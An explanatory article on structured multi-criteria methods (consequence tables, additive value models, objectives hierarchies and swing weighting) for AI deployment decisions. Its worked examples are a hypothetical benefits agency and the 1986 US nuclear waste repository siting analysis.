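# Structured multi-criteria methods for deciding on AI deployment when stakeholders disagree

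## The decision a deployer faces when stakeholders disagree

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing among options when several things matter and no common unit, such as money, covers them all. Public bodies have used it to appraise road schemes and compare sites for radioactive waste. Many organisations now face this kind of choice when they decide whether to use an AI system, and in what role. The organisation making the decision is the deployer. Its stakeholders are the people and groups who are affected by the decision or have a recognised say in it, and they often disagree about which risks and benefits matter most.

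Public benefits illustrate the difficulty. US states are bringing AI into their welfare programmes, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), while advocates warn that there is little evidence of safeguards. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes a tool that helps state employees read food-assistance cases line by line before benefits are paid. Michigan has a financial reason to want the tool, because a new federal law makes states pay a share of food-assistance costs based on how often they get payments wrong. A budget officer could therefore judge it by the payment error rate. A family applying for food assistance may care more about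 how long the decision takes, or whether the tool makes a mistake in their own case.

### Facts and values

Suppose that an agency's managers favour using an AI system to decide benefit claims and a claimants' group opposes it. They may disagree about how often the system will deny benefits to people who are entitled to them. This is a factual dispute, and a trial on past cases could narrow it. But even if they accept the same forecast, they may disagree about how many extra wrongful denials are acceptable in exchange for faster decisions. Testing can't settle that disagreement because it is about values.

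Different people need to handle each dispute. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, bases estimates of each option's performance on objective evidence, or on the judgment of subject experts where evidence is lacking. Those experts should set aside their own preferences. A chosen group of stakeholders supplies the preferences and should not estimate performance. Gregory and McDaniels (2005), in *Improving Environmental Decision Processes*, divide the work in much the same way: people whom a decision might affect say what matters to them, and technical experts describe each option's consequences and how uncertain they are.

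Public consultations often skip this division. *The Troubling Logic of Inclusivity in Environmental Consultations* (Gregory, 2017) describes hearings that give each speaker ten or fifteen minutes and end with a huge, unsorted set of concerns that mixes factual claims with the speakers' worldviews. One study of fracking identified 264 separate risks. Nobody can weigh that many risks against each other, so the officials in charge make the trade-offs themselves, which is roughly what the consultation was meant to prevent.

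Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, came close to measuring how much people still disagree when they all have the same figures. They asked 987 people in the United States, about a fifth of them welfare claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a benefits application, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Across 36 questions, the program was between one and six weeks faster than a human process that took eight weeks, and it wrongly rejected between 5 and 30 per cent more applications. People answering for themselves would accept, on average, 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. However, claimants scored the AI program 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. In a second study, of 1,462 people in the United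 Kingdom, the difference was 5.7 points.

These differences are modest on a 100-point scale. The bigger concern for a deployer is that non-claimants were unaware of them. Asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, where an accurate guess earned extra money. An agency whose staff have never claimed benefits should probably not supply claimants' values on their behalf.

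People also cared about more than speed and accuracy. When the program in the British study was as fast and as accurate as a public servant, the average answer was still 45.4, a slight lean towards the human. Telling respondents that a rejected claimant could appeal to a public servant made no statistically significant difference to their answers. An analysis that included only speed and accuracy would miss whatever else influenced those answers.

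Claimants also disagree among themselves. In *Trade-offs in Bureaucratic Justice in Universal Credit*, Tomlinson, Halliday and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,093 current or former recipients of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. Respondents chose between a decision within 24 hours with a "moderate" chance of a payment error and a decision after a month with a "very low" chance. The slower process was preferred by 56 per cent, and the faster one by 44 per cent. Some of that split may reflect different factual assumptions, since respondents could attach quite different numbers to the word "moderate". Even so, a deployer who invites one representative to speak for all claimants will hear only one side of a fairly even division.

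### The consequence table

The usual first step is therefore to write down what each option is expected to do, before anyone argues about which effects matter most. An option is a course of action under comparison, including doing nothing. A criterion is an aspect on which the options are compared, such as waiting time, and a performance measure is the scale used to record the result, such as days. A consequence table presents the expected results without weights, with options in rows and criteria in columns.

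Doing this first can settle some disagreements, because they are about a number that somebody can check. It also helps people set priorities, since they cannot sensibly say how much waiting time matters until they know whether the options differ by two days or by fifty.

This example and its figures are invented. A benefits agency has four options. Under option A, the present process, caseworkers decide without AI. Under B, an AI system advises and caseworkers decide. Under C, the system decides the clear cases and leaves the rest to caseworkers. Under D, the system decides every case, and claimants can appeal to a human. The agency compares the options on four criteria, and a lower figure is better on each.

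| Option | Wrongful denials per 10,000 claims | Waiting time (days) | Gap in error rates between groups (percentage points) | Yearly cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present process | 140 | 60 | 2 | 30 |
| B: AI advises, caseworkers decide | 80 | 40 | 3 | 34 |
| C: AI decides clear cases | 110 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| D: AI decides all, human appeal | 200 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The third column records how much more often the agency makes mistakes with one group of claimants than with another. (The gap can exceed the overall rate of wrongful denials if the group that fares worse is a small minority.)

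Option A, the present process, needs its own row because it has faults too. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Ho, 2026) cites a 44 per cent error rate among food-assistance denials in the United States. Comparing an AI system with a flawless caseworker would measure it against an option that isn't available.

Some measures are easier to find than others. Gregory and McDaniels distinguish three kinds. Natural measures record the thing itself in a familiar unit, such as days or dollars. Proxies record something correlated with it, and constructed scales are ones an analyst has to invent. If the agency could not count wrongful denials directly, it might count successful appeals, but this is a rather weak proxy because many people who are wrongly turned away never appeal. Claimants' trust in the agency would need a constructed scale, perhaps from 1 to 5, with a description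 of each level.

Values still enter at this point, however careful everyone has been. In a 1989 report on risk communication, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, supported keeping facts and values apart but warned that the separation is never complete. The report gives the example of coal mining. Over about thirty years, American mines became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally more dangerous measured by deaths per employee, because each miner dug more coal. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the first, and a union leader the second.

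The benefits agency must also choose how to measure errors. If it denies 1,000 of every 10,000 claims, then 140 wrongful denials are 1.4 per cent of all claims and 14 per cent of all denials. Only the first figure sounds tolerable. Stakeholders therefore need a say in choosing the measures, even though experts will supply the figures.

### Dominance

Once the table is complete, the agency can look for options to discard. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Nobody who accepts the table has a reason to choose a dominated option, whatever their values, so this step can narrow the choice without settling the disagreement. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), the Department for Communities and Local Government's manual for British officials, recommends checking, before dropping a dominated option, whether it has some advantage that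 the criteria leave out.

No option in the example dominates another, so all four remain under consideration. A has the smallest gap between groups, B has the fewest wrongful denials, and D has the shortest wait and the lowest cost. Each of these three is strictly best on at least one criterion, so no other option can dominate it. C isn't best on any criterion, but it beats A on denials, waiting and cost, beats B on waiting and cost, and beats D on denials and the gap between groups.

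A, keeping the present process, remains an option only because the comparison includes the gap between groups. C is better on every other criterion. An agency that never thought to measure that gap would conclude, without any argument about values, that keeping the present process was indefensible.

### Four ways to go further

Since the table alone does not pick a winner, the agency needs some way to structure the rest of the decision.

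An objectives hierarchy is a tree that breaks a broad aim, such as "run a fair benefits system", into specific, measurable objectives. It helps the agency choose the table's columns and notice when one is missing. In swing weighting, people say how much they value moving each criterion from its worst level among the options to its best. Their answers become the weights used to combine each option's results into a single score.

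Outranking methods compare the options two at a time, and one option outranks another when it does at least as well on enough criteria and not too much worse on any. A very bad result on one criterion can therefore prevent an option from outranking another, however well it does on the rest. In a negotiated tradeoff, the parties accept a loss on one criterion in return for a gain on another, or for compensation. They may redesign the options as they negotiate, and they finish with an agreement instead of a score.

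### The additive value model

Swing weights feed into a formula that much of the field uses, the additive value model:

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a), where Σ wᵢ = 1

Here vᵢ(a) is the value of option a on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. V(a) is the option's overall value, calculated by multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. The method is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another.

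Days and dollars cannot be added together, so the agency first converts each column to a scale from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. The simplest conversion is linear. For example, wrongful denials range from 80 for the best option to 200 for the worst, so Option A, with 140, is halfway between them and scores 50.

| Option | Denials | Waiting | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 100 | 20 |
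| B | 100 | 40 | 75 | 0 |
| C | 75 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A score of 0 means only that an option is the worst of the four on that criterion. B scores 0 on cost because it is the most expensive. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so it would be wrong to say that B is "twice as good" as A on denials.

The straight line is also an assumption. It implies that the tenth day of waiting is as bad as the sixtieth, but the sixtieth is probably worse for a family that runs out of savings after a month. Analysts can draw a curve instead. In the Government Analysis Function's example of a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour is worth 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 is worth only about 10.

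With equal weights of 0.25, the totals are 42.5 for A, 53.75 for B, 63.75 for C and 50 for D, so C scores highest. Equal weights are not neutral, because they give the whole range of waiting times, 50 days, the same importance as the whole range of wrongful denials, 120 per 10,000 claims. One day of waiting then counts as much as 2.4 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, a trade-off that nobody in the agency has endorsed.

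The formula also makes it possible to see what a disagreement turns on. Subtract B's total from C's:

V(C) − V(B) = 40 w(waiting) + 50 w(cost) − 25 w(denials) − 25 w(gap)

B scores higher than C if denials and the gap together carry more than two-thirds of the weight, however the remainder is split, and C scores higher if they carry less than about 61 per cent. A stakeholder who gives those two criteria a combined 30 per cent and one who gives them 50 per cent will therefore agree that C is better than B, even though their weights differ.

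The table includes cost among the weighted criteria because it is one of the things stakeholders argue about. The British Government Analysis Function instead keeps cost separate and compares it with the total benefit afterwards, so that the result fits with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It also notes that, for decisions involving public spending, government policy allows multi-criteria analysis only for narrowing a long list of options, and that the shortlist is then assessed with cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

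The model's main condition is that preferences on one criterion must not depend on the levels of the others. More strictly, the rate at which someone would trade one criterion for another must stay the same whatever the level of a third. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives the example of a trifle. How much a person enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up a score for the amount of each will not reliably pick the best trifle.

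If a stakeholder answers "it depends" in a meeting, that is a warning sign that the additive model may not fit. For example, a claimants' adviser who is asked how bad a wrongful denial is may reply that it depends on how long people have already waited, because a family that has gone two months without money is in no state to start an appeal. The additive model cannot represent that dependence, and pressing the adviser for a number would hide it.

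The manual describes two fairly simple fixes. One is to merge the criteria that interact. The agency could replace denials and waiting with a single measure, such as the number of days that eligible people go without money they are owed. The other is to set a minimum standard and, before scoring begins, remove any option that fails it. A rule that the gap between groups may not exceed 5 percentage points would remove option D, however quick and cheap it is. If people's answers still depend on the other criteria, the agency needs a more complicated formula than a weighted sum.

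## Objectives hierarchies and the 1986 ranking of US nuclear waste sites

The benefits agency's consequence table has four columns. Without the column for the gap in error rates, keeping the present process would look indefensible. The choice of columns can therefore settle a decision before anyone discusses weights. An objectives hierarchy divides a broad aim into measurable objectives, which helps people choose the columns deliberately.

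The US Department of Energy built a large objectives hierarchy in 1986 to compare five possible sites for burying nuclear waste. It published its scales, its estimates and the value judgments behind them. The Secretary of Energy then chose three sites, but not the three that ranked highest.

### Building the tree

Building an objectives hierarchy usually starts with a long list of concerns. An analyst can work down from the broad aim by dividing it into parts, or up from the concerns by grouping them into branches. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues describe both approaches in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. They also cite evidence that people deciding without help may not recognise all their own objectives, which is one reason to ask several groups.

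The next step is to separate ends from means by asking why each concern matters. In its waste analysis, the Department of Energy (1986) left "minimize air pollution" out of the tree. Air pollution matters because it harms health, scenery and wildlife, and the tree already covered all three.

For the benefits agency, "keep a human in the decision" is harder to classify as a means or an end. If claimants want a human because they expect fewer mistakes, it is a means, and the column for wrongful denials covers it. But British respondents slightly preferred a public servant even when the program was just as fast and accurate, so for some people it may be an end. It would then need its own branch in the hierarchy, perhaps "treat claimants with respect".

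Analysts then split each end goal into parts they can measure. "Run a fair benefits system" might divide into deciding correctly, deciding quickly and treating groups alike. Deciding correctly might divide again into avoiding wrongful denials and avoiding wrongful payments. The agency's table has no column for wrongful payments, which would matter to a budget officer. Splitting further is pointless once the extra detail no longer helps distinguish the options.

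Marttunen and colleagues collect several criteria from textbooks for a finished objectives hierarchy. It should cover every important consequence without counting any of them twice, and an outsider should be able to understand it. If the scores will go into an additive value model, people's preferences on one objective must not depend on the results for another.

It is easy to double count by accident. Suppose the agency adds criteria for successful appeals and upheld complaints, and each option scores the same on both as it does on wrongful denials. With equal weights, option C beat option B by 63.75 to 53.75 on the original four criteria. On all six, B beats C by 69.2 to 67.5, although the added criteria give no new information about either option.

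Trees also tend to grow too large. Specialists describe their own field in detail, scientists add indicators they already collect, and some stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they want. Analysts may accept these additions to avoid offending anyone. People tire when weighting a large tree, and splitting an objective can change how much weight they give it.

Marttunen and colleagues suggest asking participants early on how relevant each objective is to the choice at hand. Once the results are in, an analyst can look for objectives whose results rise and fall together, though this check needs some judgment. Across the agency's four options, waiting time and cost have a correlation of 0.80, but merging them would be a mistake because they are separate ends. It can even be sensible to keep an objective that does not affect the result, so that the people who raised it can see that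 somebody considered it.

### Merging the trees of different groups

Groups that disagree will often draw different hierarchies. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, described a way to combine them in his 1988 paper *Structuring Objectives for Problems of Public Interest*, which considered how to ship spent nuclear fuel from power plants to a repository. Keeney took the objectives from group discussions with people in the nuclear industry, in state governments, and in environmental and public interest organisations. He built a hierarchy for each group and then a combined one. Its main headings were health and safety, economics, equity, flexibility, scheduling, and environmental, social and political impacts.

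Merging trees is easier than agreeing on weights, because a group that thinks an objective is unimportant can accept it in the tree and give it a low weight later. The harder part of merging is noticing when two groups use the same word for different things. The agency's managers might use "accuracy" to mean the share of payments that are wrong, while claimants use it to mean the chance of being refused money they are owed.

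The Department of Energy took its objectives for the repository from its own siting guidelines, which it had written after extensive public comment. Its tree covered health and safety, the environment, social and economic effects on nearby communities, and cost, but not equity, political impacts or flexibility. The tree need not match the one for shipping fuel, which is a different decision, but people in a state that might have to take the whole country's waste could reasonably have asked for equity to be included.

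### Five sites for one repository

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the President for site characterisation, which means sinking shafts and testing the rock where the waste would go. The Department of Energy expected characterisation to cost more than $500 million per site.

In December 1984 the Department of Energy published draft assessments with a ranking based on three simple ways of combining scores. It received more than 20,000 comments, many about the ranking methods. Reviewers complained that two of the methods lacked a firm theoretical basis and that the department had not applied the third properly, according to the department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985). The department therefore started again with multiattribute utility analysis, in this case an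 additive value model that also allowed for uncertainty. Keeney and another decision analyst, Merkhofer, worked on the new analysis.

The new tree had two main branches, one for the roughly 80 years in which workers would dig, fill and seal the repository, and one for the 100,000 years after it closed.

The branch for the period after closure had only two objectives: to minimise harm to health in the first 10,000 years and in the 90,000 years after that. An earlier draft had divided long-term safety by cause, with separate objectives for ordinary geological processes, disruptive ones and human interference. But a death from leaking waste is equally bad whatever caused the leak. The final version treated the causes as scenarios, such as movement on a fault or someone drilling into the site, each with an estimated probability.

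Nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat thousands of years from now, so the department could not estimate deaths directly. As a proxy, it used the amount of radioactive material that would escape, measured against Environmental Protection Agency limits. Under that agency's assumptions, releases at the limit would cause about 700 cancer deaths over 10,000 years.

The branch for the period before closure had 14 objectives. Eight concerned deaths, divided by victim (workers or the public), cause (radiation or something else) and place (at the repository or in transport). Three concerned scenery, wildlife and historic places, one concerned effects on local communities, and two concerned the costs of the repository and of transport.

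### Constructed scales

Damage to a community has no natural unit, unlike deaths or dollars, so specialists and decision analysts spent several months writing a five-level scale for it. At level 0, about 2,000 newcomers spread out over a region of 100,000 people, and nobody loses a home or farm. At level 4, 10,000 newcomers settle in a few towns in an area of only 10,000 people. Housing has to grow by 75 per cent, old and new residents come into conflict, the economy declines once the work ends, and the repository takes much of the local water.

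Describing each level lets outsiders check a score. Each description also combines several effects, so a town with a serious housing shortage but plenty of water fits no level exactly. The specialists therefore used fractional scores, such as 0.67 for Yucca Mountain and 1.67 for Deaf Smith County.

The levels are also unevenly spaced in value. On a scale from 0 for no harm to 100 for the worst, the five levels counted as 0, 8, 20, 60 and 100, so going from level 2 to level 3 was twice as bad as going from level 0 to level 2. The scale for scenery has a similar jump, from 9 points for three minor effects to 33 for a single major one.

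### Who supplied the values

Four senior managers in the department made the value judgments, while six panels of specialists estimated what would happen at each site. The managers did not see the formal estimates, and the specialists did not see the managers' trade-offs, until an analyst combined them. This made it hard for anyone to adjust an answer to help a favourite site. But all four managers worked for the waste office, which had to build the repository, and nobody from the affected states or tribes helped set the values.

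The managers expressed every trade-off in money. They judged it worth spending $1 million to prevent one expected death among workers, and $4 million to prevent one among the public. They valued moving the community scale from its worst level to its best at $500 million, and the same change on the scenery scale at $100 million.

The score for the period before closure was then

u = 121 − (1/200) Σ KᵢCᵢ

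Here Cᵢ is the harm on measure i and Kᵢ is the value of one unit of that harm in millions of dollars. The numbers 121 and 200 only put the results on a scale from 0 to 100, on which one point is worth $200 million. At Richton Dome, for example, the specialists expected 5.3 members of the public to die in transport accidents, which at $4 million each adds $21.2 million to the sum. The site's effect on communities was at level 2, or 20 points, which at $5 million a point adds another $100 million.

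For the period after closure, a score of 100 meant no releases and 0 meant releases at the legal limit. The managers had to decide how much the first 10,000 years mattered compared with the next 90,000, so they compared two imaginary sites. The first leaks almost nothing for 10,000 years and then 100 times the limit over the next 90,000. The second leaks ten times the limit in the early period and almost nothing later. One could prefer the first because regulations stress the early period, or the second because it leaks far less in total. After considerable discussion, the managers treated the two as equally bad, because each leaks roughly the same amount per year during its leaking period. Giving the two sites equal scores requires weights of 0.526 for the early period and 0.474 for the later one.

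### The ranking

The second to fourth columns below show the harms before closure, converted into millions of dollars, so lower is better. In the last column, higher is better.

| Site and rock | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Cost | Total before closure | Score after closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada (tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash) | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 | 99.98 |
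| Richton Dome, Mississippi (salt) | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 | 99.99 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas (salt) | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 | 99.98 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah (salt) | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 | 99.99 |
| Hanford, Washington (basalt, a rock made of lava) | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 | 99.76 |

The sites were almost indistinguishable after closure. Hanford's expected releases were about 22 times those of the best site, but still only 0.24 per cent of the legal limit. Releases at that level would cause fewer than two deaths in 10,000 years on the Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions.

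Cost determined the ranking for the period before closure. The most and least expensive sites differed by $5.45 billion, while the largest difference on all other factors combined was equivalent to $158 million. The Department of Energy traced this to its earlier screening, which had removed sites that looked bad for safety or the environment without considering cost, so the remaining sites were similar in everything but cost.

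The overall ranking was therefore Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon and Hanford. Under the department's main estimates, this order held unless the period after closure received about 99 per cent or more of the weight. A weight that high implies accepting more than 350 cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards.

The ranking was less secure if the geology turned out badly. Under pessimistic assumptions about releases, Yucca Mountain fell out of the top three once the period after closure had more than about 35 per cent of the weight. That weight means accepting roughly two deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. The department's own guidelines said the period after closure should come first, so this isn't an extreme position.

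### The Secretary's choice

On 28 May 1986 Secretary of Energy John Herrington announced that the President had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. The selection included Hanford, which had ranked last, and left out Richton Dome, which had ranked second. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, reported that the same three sites had come out on top in the criticised 1984 draft, even though the method was entirely new. At the press conference, the head of the waste office declined to rank the three.

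The department had said in 1985, before it had any results, that the method would not decide the matter by itself, so it would be too simple to say that it ignored the analysis it had commissioned. Its guidelines also required a second step, in which it would consider the diversity of the rocks and their surroundings. The National Academy of Sciences' waste board, which reviewed the work, also thought the method was more useful for showing what a decision depended on than for making the decision.

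The second step made sense because the Secretary was choosing three sites to investigate, and a good set of three may not be the three best individual sites. If two are in salt, an unexpected flaw in salt would make both fail.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each site has a 20 per cent chance of failing its tests, and the salt sites always fail together. If the department investigates Yucca Mountain and two salt sites, it has a 4 per cent chance (0.2 × 0.2) of ending up with no usable site. Replacing one of the salt sites with Hanford reduces this to 0.8 per cent, provided that Hanford's failure is independent of the others. Hanford's high cost hardly counts against it here, because the department would build there only if the other two sites failed.

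The benefits agency would face the same issue if it chose two options to try. C and B score highest, but both may rely on the same AI system, and a serious fault in that system would leave the agency with neither.

Diversity can therefore justify choosing Hanford, however badly it scored in the ranking. Three of the five sites were in salt, so choosing three different rocks meant taking Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one salt site. (Someone who counted Richton's salt dome and Deaf Smith's flat salt beds as different rocks would have found the top three sites diverse enough already.) The ranking could still help to choose among the three salt sites. Richton Dome ranked highest of these, and diversity gives no reason to prefer Deaf Smith.

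Leaving out cost does give one. The department's guidelines placed cost among the least important factors, and its report includes rankings without it:

| What the comparison includes | Top three sites |
|---|---|
| Everything | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
| Everything except cost, with up to about 57 per cent of the weight on the period after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford |
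| Everything except cost, with more weight than that on the period after closure | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome |
| Health and safety only | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

The second row contains exactly the three sites that the Secretary chose. If the period after closure is also left out, Hanford comes first. Deaf Smith is the only site that appears in every row, which counts in its favour. But its lead over Richton Dome when cost is left out is worth only $10 million before closure, whereas Richton Dome leads by $640 million when cost is included.

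A deeper problem with dropping cost is that it discards the managers' judgments, already given, about how much money they would spend to prevent a death or protect a town. A guideline that calls cost "least important" also doesn't settle how much it should count. Even if each dollar matters very little, cost can decide the ranking when the sites differ by billions of dollars and by little else. The department's own report warns against reading weights as measures of importance without looking at the range of results.

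Hanford's first place also depends on the low value the managers put on lives. It did best on the environment and communities but worst on health and safety, mainly because the specialists expected 43 of its workers to die in accidents, compared with 18 at Yucca Mountain. Multiplying the values for deaths by 1.3 puts Yucca Mountain ahead of Hanford on the effects before closure other than cost, and slightly more than doubling them drops Hanford to fourth. The department tested values five and 25 times higher and correctly found that the full ranking stayed the same. But cost dominated that ranking, so the test did not show whether a ranking without cost would also stay the same.

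The same thing can happen to the benefits agency. With equal weights on all four criteria, C beats B. If the agency drops cost and weights the other three equally, B scores 71.7 and C 68.3. A deployer may have good reasons for leaving cost out, but it should give them before it knows which option will benefit.

The department could legitimately choose a portfolio, and it had a respectable case for including Hanford but a much weaker one for choosing Deaf Smith over Richton Dome. Five sites allow only ten possible sets of three, so it could have compared the sets openly, with estimates of how likely the sites in each were to fail together. It left this comparison to a separate report, on the grounds that it was difficult and analysts rarely did it, so the most important judgment in the decision was made outside the formal analysis that was meant to make such judgments explicit.

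### A repeat with 15 students

The four managers' values were also open to question. In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle tested how much those values mattered by repeating the analysis with 15 students at an environmental college in Washington, the state where Hanford is. Professors at the college rewrote or extended the constructed scales. The students then supplied the value judgments, with at least three working separately on each measure. Weiner and Quiggle kept the department's assessment of how each site performed.

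These are the scores for the period before closure, where higher is better:

| Site | Department's managers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 75.7 | 68.0 |
| Richton Dome | 70.1 | 71.3 |
| Deaf Smith | 66.9 | 70.3 |
| Davis Canyon | 61.3 | 55.8 |
| Hanford | 48.5 | 57.7 |

Yucca Mountain dropped from first to third, and Davis Canyon, which is near a national park, fell to last. The ranking changed mainly because the students viewed cost differently, and it was no longer the main influence on the result. Some could not name any amount that would be too much to pay.

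Even so, the same three sites ranked highest for both groups, though in a different order, and Hanford was not among them. The students' answers therefore cast doubt on Yucca Mountain's first place but do not support the Secretary's selection.

The experiment used only 15 students, who are not a representative sample of the public. Weiner and Quiggle reply that the department had relied on only five managers (the department itself counted four). They also changed the scales and the people at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed, and they tested only the main set of estimates. They think the biggest flaw is that they relied on the department's assessment of the sites, which experts from states, tribes and other agencies should have helped to make. They recommend that a representative group of stakeholders supply the values whenever the public is meant to have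 a say. Otherwise, they argue, a simpler method would work just as well.

### What Congress did

States sued over the selection, but in 1987 Congress amended the law and named Yucca Mountain as the only site to investigate. This ended the search for a diverse set of sites, which would have protected against the failure of any one site. Weiner and Quiggle note that no methodical analysis supported this step and that political feasibility was apparently the only criterion.

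Congress approved the Yucca Mountain project in 2002 despite strong opposition, including from the Western Shoshone people, and ended its federal funding in 2011. In 2026 the repository is still a proposal. The site had ranked first in 1986, but it failed because the people who would have to live with the repository did not accept it. The objectives hierarchy had not included their acceptance.

### Britain's committee

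Nirex, the British nuclear industry's waste company, searched for a site in the 1980s and 1990s and chose Sellafield in Cumbria, but the search failed in 1997 when the government refused the company's plan for an underground rock laboratory there. Before a new search began, the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which worked from 2003 to 2006, compared ways of managing the waste. It shortlisted four options: interim storage, near-surface disposal, deep geological disposal and phased deep geological disposal.

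Nearly 200 experts advised the committee and assessed each option against 11 main criteria, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The criteria included safety, security, cost, feasibility, the environment and the burden on future generations. A citizens' panel gave its view of which criteria mattered. The American department had divided the work in roughly the same way, but had not involved members of the public in discussing the values.

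The assessment produced no obvious winner. Most options performed about equally on most criteria, and none was consistently good or bad. When options are this close, the result depends on a few criteria and their weights, so a small change in someone's priorities could reverse it.

Besides doing the weighted analysis, the committee judged each option as a whole and compared the two results. An overall judgment can take account of things that the criteria miss, but it is also easier to skew towards a conclusion that people already favour, because nobody has to write down a trade-off. Using both methods is a useful check, since any difference between the results has to be explained. The American Secretary also made an overall judgment, but only after the ranking was complete, so it looked like a way around the analysis.

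In July 2006 the committee recommended deep geological disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready, and proposed that communities should volunteer to host it. The government adopted that approach, and councils in Cumbria volunteered to discuss hosting the repository. In January 2013 the two borough councils voted to continue, but Cumbria County Council voted to withdraw, which ended the search there. The committee had compared disposal methods without having to choose a community to host the waste, and its analysis could not be used to determine which council's consent would be enough.

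## An experiment on swing weighting with nuclear waste sites

The Department of Energy's four managers and the 15 students in Washington state ranked the 1986 sites differently because they valued costs and harms differently. But the weights in an additive value model also depend on how an analyst asks for them. In 1991 three researchers tested swing weighting, a common way of asking, against three other methods on the same kind of decision about where to bury nuclear waste in the United States.

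### Giving points to swings

The analyst asks someone to imagine an option that combines the worst level of every criterion found among the real options. For the benefits agency, this means 200 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims, a 60-day wait, a 6-point gap in error rates between groups and a yearly cost of $34 million. The person then chooses one criterion to improve to its best level among the options. This improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. They rate the other swings against it, so a swing worth half as much to them gets 50. The analyst divides each swing's points by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

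Suppose the agency puts these questions to a group of claimants' advocates and to its own managers.

| Swing from worst to best | Advocates' points | Advocates' weight | Managers' points | Managers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, from 200 to 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Gap, from 6 to 2 points | 60 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Waiting, from 60 to 10 days | 30 | 0.15 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Cost, from $34 million to $14 million | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.50 |

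Multiplying each option's scores by these weights gives the totals below. The last column uses the average of the two groups' weights (0.35 for denials, 0.175 for the gap, 0.20 for waiting and 0.275 for cost).

| Option | Advocates | Managers | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: present process | 56 | 25 | 40.5 |
| B: AI advises, caseworkers decide | 78.5 | 33.75 | 56.1 |
| C: AI decides clear cases | 67 | 62.5 | 64.75 |
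| D: AI decides all, human appeal | 20 | 75 | 47.5 |

The advocates prefer B and the managers prefer D. With averaged weights C comes first, although neither group ranks it first, because it is a fairly strong second choice for both. (Averaging assumes that both groups answered honestly and deserve equal influence, and stakeholders may dispute either.)

Before using the weights, the analyst should check what they imply in ordinary units. If the agency decides 100,000 claims a year, the swing on denials means 1,200 fewer wrongful denials a year. The managers gave this swing 40 points and gave 100 to saving $20 million, which implies they would spend up to $8 million a year on it, or about $6,700 per wrongful denial avoided. The advocates rated the same swing ten times as highly as saving $20 million, which implies they would spend up to $200 million a year, or about $167,000 per wrongful denial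 avoided.

The advocates' figure is about six times the cost of the agency's most expensive option. They may mean it, or they may have given cost a low number because they dislike weighing money against people's benefits at all. The analyst should show them the figure and let them revise their points. A revision may not matter much here, because if their other points stay the same, B remains their first choice until the swing on cost gets more than 56 points.

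### Why "importance" is not enough

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, object to asking people how important each criterion is, though many would find that question more natural. They argue that it is not properly defined, because the answer depends on how much is at stake. Saving $20 million may matter more than preventing one wrongful denial, but preventing 1,200 wrongful denials surely matters more than saving $20.

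Real participants run into this problem. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a wind farm study in which the options differed by one point on a ten-point scale of public acceptance and by 117 million euros in investment costs. One stakeholder gave the one-point difference seven times as much weight as the cost difference. That could be a sincere judgment, but the stakeholder may equally have been thinking about public acceptance in general rather than this one-point difference.

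Explaining swing weighting does not always help. Parnell and Trainor taught it at West Point, the US military academy, where students said they understood it but went back to weighting by importance when the criteria seemed familiar. To address this, Parnell and Trainor use a grid. Participants place each criterion in a column for its importance to the decision and a row for how much it varies, and a criterion that is high on both must get the most weight. The US Army used the grid in 2005 to compare about 100 of its installations before deciding which to close.

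### Four methods and 200 people

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, compared four weighting methods by asking 200 people to weight criteria for evaluating US nuclear waste repository sites. The table shows a typical question for each method and the answer that would match the points given by the benefits agency's managers.

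| Method | Question | Matching answer |
|---|---|---|
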